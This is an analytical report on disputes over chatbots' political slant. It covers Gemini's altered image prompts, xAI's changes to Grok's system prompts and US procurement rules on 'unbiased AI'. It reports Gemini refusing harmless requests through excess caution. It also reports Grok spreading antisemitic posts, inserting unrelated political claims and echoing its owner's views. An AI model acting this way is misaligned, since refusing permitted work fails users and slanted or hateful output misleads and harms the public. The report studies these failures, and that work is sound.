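Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, gave the Post two possible explanations. Google might have added ethnic terms to requests, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have ranked finished pictures by skin tone, so that if Gemini drew ten pictures and showed four, those of darker-skinned people could be shown first. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* stated that Gemini rewrote requests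 in the first way. Rewriting also better explains Gemini's pictures of Founding Fathers who weren't white, because ranking can only choose among pictures that already exist, and an image model trained on the web would probably draw few like that.

Google's own account was less specific. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, blamed two things. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not mention rewritten requests. A member of the Gemini staff, whose reply the AI Incident Database reproduces, said Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and would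 make adjustments for historical ones.

Most of the critics wanted Gemini to make historically accurate pictures and to draw white people when asked. Google agreed with both demands and stopped Gemini from drawing people while it worked on the changes. The feature returned that August, at first for paying customers using English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*.

Some critics saw more than a technical failure. House Republicans shared a New York Post cover about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America". The technology blogger Ben Thompson blamed Google's culture and called for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign. Gemini had also equated Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's in a text answer. Pichai told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and promised new product guidelines and more testing before launches.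 Albergotti (2024) published the memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, but thought the affair wasn't really about bias. He argued that nobody at Google had set out to draw a female pope and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong.

Albergotti is probably right that the false pictures were accidental. But Google deliberately aimed to show a range of people, and that was a choice about values it made for everyone who used Gemini. How often Gemini drew false pictures is unclear. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked it for an engineer, a teacher and several other ordinary subjects, and it drew white people.

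Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed inadequate testing and admitted that the company didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*). He added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would also find answers that felt far left. Investors had meanwhile cut about $90 billion from the market value of Google's parent company, so profit alone would have been reason enough to retreat.

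### Grok and its owner

Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and he promoted it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Grok also answers questions publicly on X, the social network Musk owns, where people of all political views tag it to settle arguments. The values it expresses by default therefore reach many people who never chose a conservative chatbot. If Musk had wanted only to give like-minded people a chatbot that suited them, Grok would be the clearest case in this dispute of opposing sides sharing control of AI's values.

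Grok's early answers disappointed Musk. In December 2023 the researcher David Rozado published Political Compass test results that placed Grok on the left. According to Business Insider, Musk thought Rozado's chart exaggerated the problem but promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". He also criticized the test's questions as crude. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the same test and acknowledged that it was an imperfect proxy for a chatbot's leanings.

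Musk has blamed Grok's lean on its training text. In remarks that Social Media Today quoted, he said the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense, because "the right doesn't write very much". He has a point about the direction, since the training datasets that Ceron and colleagues sampled contained more left-wing than right-wing text. But xAI repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt, which was much quicker than changing the training text.

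The first change to Grok's prompt that caused a scandal protected Musk. In February 2025, users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and show its reasoning, which revealed an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, replied that the change was made by an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces this incident and the ones that followed.

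On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. A system prompt accompanies every question, so an instruction there would explain why the subject came up in unrelated replies. Grok didn't fully endorse the claim of genocide. In the baseball reply, it called the claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts and officials had rejected it.

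xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called this a violation of its policies and "core values". It didn't name the person. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk often shared claims about violence against white South Africans, and that the Trump administration had just admitted dozens of them as refugees. That gives a motive to anyone at xAI who wanted to please Musk, but it doesn't show that he ordered the change.

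xAI promised that no employee would be able to change the prompt without review and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Later tests of Grok relied on xAI's old prompts.

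### The posts praising Hitler

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use as training material. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

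Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's prompt, instructing it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right. Fortune (2025) described an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

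On 8 July Grok went much further, posting that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism" and naming Hitler as the best historical figure to deal with the supposed problem. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline for a time and deleted posts. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

xAI then tried to find the cause by experiment, testing which lines of the instructions produced the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduces its statement, which blames three. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to answer "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to match whatever was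 already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

Many outsiders blamed the newer line about politically incorrect claims, and the timing supports them, but xAI's list didn't include it. The company had an obvious interest in blaming a technical fault rather than a political instruction, though it had also run experiments that outsiders couldn't. The two explanations overlap, since the first line on xAI's list also encouraged Grok to offend the politically correct. That line, combined with an instruction to copy the tone of the conversation, would make it much easier for an antisemitic user to get antisemitic replies.

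xAI apologised "deeply" for "horrific behavior", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. It kept the political aim, however. The revised prompt again invited politically incorrect claims, provided that "empirical evidence" supported them, and told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on controversial questions.

A newer model, Grok 4, showed that an owner's views can affect a chatbot without any instruction to follow them. When users asked about abortion, immigration or the Middle East, its visible reasoning sometimes included a search for Musk's posts. xAI explained, in a statement also quoted by Willison (2025), that a question such as "What do you think?" led the model to reason that an AI has no opinions, and then to look up what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would align with the company. xAI added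 an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Musk would have had little reason to allow that instruction if his only aim had been to have Grok repeat his opinions.

### Grok's answers before and after

The best evidence on how far these changes moved Grok comes from the New York Times. Its reporters tested the different system prompts that xAI had used over time by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives examples, some of which appear below.

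| Prompt in 2025 | What changed | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The version before Musk's June complaint | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, for lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | xAI asked for politically incorrect claims | Linked the left to more violent incidents |
| 8 July | The day of the antisemitic posts | Put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" |
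| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two |

By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on the economy and government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left, so Musk had some control over the overall direction, but only loosely.

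A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the Times examined thousands of answers. The reporters compared prompts, so their test measured the effect of xAI's instructions and would mostly have missed any changes in training.

Musk also intervened over individual answers. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reported that Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his. xAI says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", but Musk replaced one contestable answer with another that he preferred. A neutral chatbot might have listed several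 threats or explained that people disagree.

xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the company's editorial instructions. On the same questions, that version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the underlying model probably didn't cause the rightward answers on X. Selling this version is also evidence against the theory that Musk wanted to spread his values as widely as possible. The slanted version went to X users, the audience most likely to enjoy it, which fits a commercial motive, although X is also where Musk argues about politics.

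Musk did accept a public apology and several embarrassing reversals. But xAI made most of the changes in the system prompt, where they were easy to undo, and it went back and forth on them within days. His request for politically incorrect facts was a step towards more lasting control through training, but xAI has published much less about its training than about its prompts.

The publicity may have reduced Grok's influence. The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, argued that people might trust an AI that seems to work like magic, but would be as suspicious of one its owner visibly controls as they are of a newspaper or cable channel.

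### Missouri's letters and Meta's concessions

The day after Grok praised Hitler, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to four of its competitors, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, accusing them of bias against Trump. He objected to how chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. Of six chatbots, three had put Trump last and one had declined to rank anybody. Bailey suggested such answers might break Missouri's law against deceptive business practices, and asked for internal records on how the companies chose or suppressed content.

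Bailey presented his demand as a defence of truth. He argued that Trump could not belong at the bottom, because Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, had brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and had Jewish family members. These facts support a higher ranking but don't settle it, because the ranking depends on how one weighs a president's foreign policy against, say, his remarks about Jewish voters. A neutral chatbot would have declined to give a ranking or explained the disagreement. Microsoft's Copilot was the one chatbot that had declined, but Bailey sent Microsoft a letter too.

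Bailey seems to have wanted chatbots that serve the whole country to give a different answer. This demand comes closer than any earlier one to meeting the test of reach. If Bailey was only protecting consumers, he should also have questioned xAI, whose chatbot had produced antisemitic content the day before. A letter also takes little effort, so campaign signalling explains the episode about as well.

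When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it had already conceded that all leading language models had "historically" leaned left on debated political and social topics, which it blamed on the text available on the internet. It wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either. By Meta's own measurements, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. It showed a strong political lean about half as often as that version, and about as often as Grok.

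The same month, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation. Its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck wanted damages and a correction, which anyone could reasonably want after such an error, whatever their politics. A Meta executive, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly. The settlement that August went beyond remedying the error by making Starbuck an adviser to Meta on "ideological and political bias" in its AI.

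That role gave a campaigner from one side a say in the default answers of a chatbot that people on both sides use, and Meta announced no equivalent role for a liberal critic. But an adviser can't order a company to retrain its model. Meta also had more ordinary reasons to agree than a wish to change the country's politics, since agreeing could end a lawsuit and improve its relations with the party in power.

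### Congress and the Democrats

In Congress, Republicans have mostly asked for records. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and Meta, but not xAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether it had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

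Jordan then turned to foreign governments, subpoenaing Altman in November 2025 for information about OpenAI's dealings with regulators abroad, including in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil. He argued that companies tend to apply one content policy worldwide, so a foreign rule could change what Americans read, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, this time including xAI, to restate that his subpoenas covered communications with European officials. The companies had by then handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

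On its face, Jordan's complaint was that governments shouldn't press companies to change what chatbots say, which Bailey had done in Missouri. Jordan didn't ask for any particular answer, conservative or otherwise. His inquiry has also taken more effort than a single letter, since it has lasted more than a year and involved subpoenas. If the committee looked as hard at pressure from its own side, it would be clearer whether the inquiry protects free speech in general or only speech that Republicans like.

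Democrats have also pressured chatbot companies, but rarely over a chatbot's political lean. In August 2024 five secretaries of state, four of them Democrats, wrote to Musk because Grok had given users false information about ballot deadlines after Biden left the presidential race. They asked for Grok to send people with voting questions to a reliable website, and X made the change. The request was about accuracy, which could benefit voters of either party. In January 2026 California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images of women and children. Common Sense Media (2026) cites the investigation in its risk assessment of Grok.

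The closest Democratic counterpart to the Republican campaign was an effort to keep chatbots as they were. In July 2025 Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged the heads of leading AI companies to resist Trump's order on "woke" AI. This difference between the parties is weak evidence of which is more willing to share control of AI's values. Most tests had placed the popular chatbots to the left of centre, so Democrats had less to complain about and could defend the companies' independence without hurting their own side. xAI has sued Colorado over the state's anti-discrimination rules for AI.

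## The US order against "woke AI" and its contract terms, July 2025 to October 2026

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which made chatbots' political slant a factor in federal purchasing. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that meet two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles. The order does not restrict which chatbots companies sell to the public, and a later president can revoke it.

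### The order's reasons and its two principles

The order's first section calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. Its definition of DEI in AI includes discrimination, the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. These are very different things, since a false statement about race is an error whatever one's politics, while psychologists study unconscious bias and disagree about it.

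The order gives three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which matches the Gemini affair of February 2024, more than a year before the order. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples concern a left-wing slant. They don't include Grok's praise of Hitler, which came fifteen days before Trump signed the order.

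The first principle, "truth-seeking", applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The other principle, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

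Under that exception, a model may make the case against affirmative action when a federal speechwriter asks for it. A developer could also argue that a slant is readily visible because the developer has published the system prompt that creates it. The order supports this reading, because it lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish their guidelines, so all three could make this argument. But the ban on manipulating responses has no exception for disclosure, and a clerk who uses the chatbot at work may never see a document that the vendor gave the purchasing office.

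The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, because it excludes any political lean the developer didn't aim for. The experiments described earlier suggest that much of a model's lean comes from its training text and from datasets that nobody chose for their politics.

If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. The agency must first give the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. Nobody can sue to enforce the order itself, because it expressly creates no legal rights against the government.

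### What a buyer has to ask for

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, 120 days to write detailed instructions. OMB's director issued them after 141 days, on 11 December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word but omits the phrase "such as DEI". It doesn't mention DEI at all, so an agency that works from the memorandum has a rule against ideological dogmas in general.

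The memorandum covers any LLM that an agency procures, including one inside a larger software product, but not a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. It exempts national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. The contract terms don't apply to models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence, but the agency should still check those models against the principles before using them.

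If the memorandum does apply, the buyer must always request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

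Large developers routinely publish the first three, so they can meet this minimum with little extra work. The buyer learns little about slant from it unless the card includes a test for slant.

Agencies can ask for more information if they need it, and the memorandum suggests that chatbots for the public may call for extra documents. An agency can request the system prompt, especially any instructions on how the model should answer when information is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask about the types of output that filters block, any training done abroad, and the changes a reseller has made to another developer's model. Under the memorandum, agencies should not, where practicable, demand the model's trained parameters, which developers guard closely.

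The agency buying a model can also ask whether the developer changed it to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government. This covers China's rule on core socialist values, European law and the laws of American states. An agency has an obvious reason to find out whether foreign censors shaped a model its staff will use, but less need to know about compliance with a state's anti-discrimination law, which its own employees may live under. The memorandum provides only for disclosure, but it lets agencies use disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in advance, so a company could be at a disadvantage for having obeyed a state law.

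To assess bias, the memorandum suggests using results from tests with "prompt pairs". A tester writes two requests that differ only in which political side they take, such as one for a letter supporting a policy and one for a letter opposing it, and compares the answers. The memorandum sets no pass mark, but its Chinese counterpart does, so a company in China can tell in advance whether it will pass.

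The buyer should then write into the contract that these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". A material term is important enough that breaking it can justify ending the contract. OMB wants the label to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. For this reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully.

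Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for employees to report offending outputs. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends, unless OMB's director extends it. That date suggests the administration was not trying to bind its successors, although the order behind the memorandum has no expiry date.

### One purchase from start to finish

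The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned OMB's memorandum into instructions for the department's buyers. It appeared on 8 May, two months after the deadline. In an invented example, an office in the department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy policy, and a reseller offers a well-known developer's model for $2 million.

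1. The contracting officer records that the purchase involves AI, and the office assesses its likely effects on matters such as privacy, civil rights and security. It rates the chatbot as moderate impact. A high rating would have required written agreement from the department's chief AI officer, as well as legal and cybersecurity approval.
2. The office invites bids. It describes the intended use, sets a minimum accuracy, and demands a plan for testing and reducing bias. It requests the four standard items and, because the public will use the chatbot, the system prompt and the results of bias tests.
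3. The reseller gets most of the documents from the developer. It also discloses that it has added its own instruction not to take sides on new pipelines. If the developer won't cooperate, the reseller will have much less to show, a problem that OMB's memorandum acknowledges.
4. The department tests the chatbot before launch, using 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair asks for a letter supporting an energy project and a letter opposing it.
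5. The department signs a contract that includes its clause on the principles. The clause also binds subcontractors at every level.
6. After launch, the department keeps checking whether the answers drift, and the vendor reports important updates to the model. If a user reports a slanted answer, the department asks for a correction, and it can end the contract if the vendor refuses.

The difficult judgment comes at the fourth step. Suppose the chatbot writes both letters in 184 of the 200 pairs, only the letter opposing the project in 13, and only the letter in favour in 3. If its refusals had no political lean, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the lean is probably real. But the chatbot treats the two sides differently in only 16 of the 200 pairs. The memorandum doesn't set a limit, so one official could reasonably accept the chatbot and another could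 reasonably reject it.

The test also can't show whether anyone put the lean there on purpose, and the ban on encoding partisan judgments depends on that. The official would probably skip that question and ask the reseller to fix the chatbot. The reseller would add a line to the system prompt and run the pairs again. That may be enough, although Liu and colleagues found that a prompt barely changed the lean of some models in which it was strongly trained.

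The department's instructions do not cover its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run its national laboratories. Other agencies wrote their own terms. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued five AI clauses to carry out the order and several other directives. Their titles cover privacy and data, transparency, dependence on a single vendor, testing, and high-impact uses, but none refers to ideology.

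### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a clause in its contracts can affect much of the government's AI buying. GSA published its first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, just after the government's dispute with Anthropic about limits on AI use. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called that dispute a "very public breakup".

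GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) went further than the order in several respects. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, with no exception for judgments that a user requests or can see. Read literally, that could have caused problems for vendors of models built to write campaign-style speeches on request. The draft also required contractors to use only American AI. The government could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks and keep them secret, so a vendor might fail a test without learning what was in it. But contractors only had to make "commercial efforts" to meet the principles.

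GSA took comments until 3 April and published a revised draft on 17 June. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the revision dropped the reference to DEI and apparently the American-only rule, but kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas". It also listed the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model consults as ways a contractor might break the ban on partisan judgments. A company can quickly write a separate system prompt for the government, but training data and fine-tuning usually shape the model that all its customers use. This draft would therefore have given companies more reason to change their public chatbots too.

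The revision offered vendors better financial terms. The government would have to give written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract, and there would be a limit on the decommissioning costs it could recover, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

More than 75 comments had arrived by August, many of them described in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that contractors who only supply someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its software platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to write a government-wide rule.

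GSA issued its final text at the end of September, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed most of the ideological wording.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ideological dogmas" | Banned, with DEI as the example | Banned, without an example | No ban |
| Partisan judgments | The contractor may not encode them intentionally | The same, with a list of methods that includes training and prompts | No ban |
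| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to make the model truthful | The model must put accuracy and objectivity first | "Reasonable efforts" to do so |
| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after a breach | The contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The remaining duty is close to the truth-seeking principle, and the neutrality principle has largely disappeared. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase also used in the March draft. Contractors must also supply, on request, their methods of testing for the "unbiased AI principles", though the clause no longer lists them. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's answers.

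The cap removes much of a vendor's financial risk. If the $2 million chatbot in the example had come through a GSA contract and cost $700,000 to remove, the vendor would pay at most $500,000 and the government would pay the rest. But the government can now suspend a model more easily. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers can stop using it without waiting for a benchmark result, and the clause no longer ties the suspension to a problem the vendor can fix.

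The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is an important feature, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She thinks the changes show how "unworkable" the requirement is, both technically and contractually (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But GSA can't repeal a presidential order, so agencies that buy through GSA still have to include terms on both principles and may have to write the neutrality term themselves.

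The Pentagon took that course on 20 October, the day after GSA's clause came into force, in a memo from John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memo provides three templates: a form on which the office buying the AI chooses how much disclosure to require, wording for the invitation to bid, and wording for the contract itself. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory but let each part of the military adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. The templates came seven months after OMB's deadline and bring the principles back into new contracts at the largest federal department, except for those covering the national security systems that OMB exempted.

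### A buyer's choice and a company's speech

The government argues that any buyer may decide what it buys. The order states that the government "should be hesitant" to regulate private AI but has a duty, when buying AI with public money, to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. This defence is sound within limits. A department that answers questions from citizens of all political views has a reason to want a neutral chatbot, just as it has a reason to want neutral civil servants. Some critics accept this. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will that people "very much do want" the government to evaluate models for bias.

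McSherry complained that nobody knows what "ideological content" means, and that an official could use the phrase to reject any content he disliked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) had argued similarly in August, jointly with EFF and two other groups. They called the requirements "technically infeasible, poorly defined, and vulnerable to political misuse", and pointed out that GSA had not explained how a developer should measure objectivity or historical accuracy.

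Suppose a federal personnel officer asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Under the truth-seeking principle, the model should summarize the research and acknowledge where it conflicts. But the order counts the "incorporation" of unconscious bias as DEI, and DEI is its example of a dogma that models may not favour. A sensible official would accept a balanced summary, but a vendor that stands to lose a contract may not want to rely on that and could instruct the model to avoid the subject. Chinese companies have a similar problem with the vague ban on harming "the nation's image", though they also face a limit on refusals.

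EPIC and its partners also feared that developers would modify their models to suit whichever administration held office. Since developers often sell the same underlying model to everybody, a change made for the government could affect chatbots the public uses. How likely this is depends mostly on whether a company changes the model itself or only its prompt. xAI already sold businesses a version of Grok without the editorial instructions it used on X, so developers can clearly offer different versions to different customers. A company that wanted to please Washington with little effort would start with the prompt. The final GSA clause also dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments through training data or fine-tuning, which had been the strongest reason to change the shared model. The clause still mentions training, but only in the duty to make reasonable efforts towards factual answers.

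It is hard to find a change to a public chatbot that clearly resulted from the order. Anthropic and Meta, for instance, were already working on their models' political balance before Trump signed it. The order may have encouraged companies to continue, but they also had to consider their customers and a hostile Congress.

American free-speech law supports each side in part. The Supreme Court generally lets the government choose what it pays for. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed the positions the groups took outside the funded work. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for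 their speech.

Under these decisions, an agency that sets terms for the chatbot it uses itself appears to be making an ordinary purchase. A company would have a much better case if an agency dropped it because of what its public chatbot told voters, at least if courts treated a chatbot's answers as the company's speech. The order and the contract terms apply to the models that agencies buy, so they are easier to defend in court.

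The administration's critics have better grounds for doubting that its standard is neutral. The order names one ideology, gives three examples of slant from the same side and has "woke" in its title, all of which encourages officials to look for slant in one direction. The wording became more even-handed as it passed from the White House to OMB and then to GSA. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of EPIC's partners, thought GSA's final clause offers less opportunity for political misuse than the drafts did, but told Will that it still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

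This history suggests that the administration was not making a determined attempt to control what everybody's chatbot says. The order doesn't stop Democrats from using a chatbot that suits them, and the administration let its own agencies miss deadlines and delete most of the neutrality wording. The government's preferences as a buyer explain much of the contract language, but not the order's title or its list of grievances, which make more sense as a message to voters. The order's opening lines do show some concern with chatbots outside government, since they describe how "Americans of all ages" will depend on AI, but the administration chose a method that reaches those Americans only indirectly.

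### Enforcement up to October 2026

Neither the trade-press reports by Will and Harper nor the law firms' alerts mention a contract that an agency refused or ended because a model broke the Unbiased AI Principles. There may still have been some, because an agency can pass over a bid without announcing why. But ending a large AI contract over political slant would have made the news, especially in a year when the government was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. That dispute was still before a federal appeals court in late October (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

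This is partly because the GSA clause and the Pentagon templates were only days old by then. The procedure also makes termination unlikely, because a vendor accused of slant gets a chance to correct it, and changing a system prompt costs far less than losing the contract.

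## Federal action against state anti-discrimination rules for AI, December 2025 to December 2026

The order against "woke AI" applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has also used lawsuits and consumer law against states whose rules it says force companies to slant the models everyone uses. Its main target has been Colorado, which in May 2024 passed SB 24-205, a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

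Opponents of Colorado's law argue that it would have made developers build the state's views on race and sex into their models, although it didn't tell chatbots how to discuss immigration or history. Whether they are right depends largely on the legal idea of disparate impact.

### Colorado's law and disparate impact

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced important decisions about people. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its requirements. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and the discrimination risks of its intended uses. A bank or employer using the system had to assess its effects and tell people when it played a part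 in a decision about them. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

Discrimination here included both unequal treatment, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman, and disparate impact, where a rule that ignores sex still excludes many more women than men.

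Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs. The employer's model isn't given the applicants' sex, but it marks down those with gaps in their employment. More of the women have taken time off to raise children, so the model shortlists 50 men and 30 women. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. A shortlist of the same length would need about 44 men and 36 women to get above 80%.

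That change makes the model less accurate only if employment gaps predict how well people work. If they don't, the model has been rejecting capable women for no reason, and ignoring the gaps will improve the shortlist. But if the original 80 were the strongest applicants, six men will lose their places to six weaker candidates. Federal employment law accounts for this possibility by letting an employer keep a criterion that has a disparate impact if it is job-related and necessary to the business. The opponents worry that a company facing penalties will adjust the results anyway to be safe.

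### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, the same day OMB sent agencies its instructions on unbiased AI. The order criticizes state rules that could "embed ideological bias within models" and claims that Colorado's law forces models "to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

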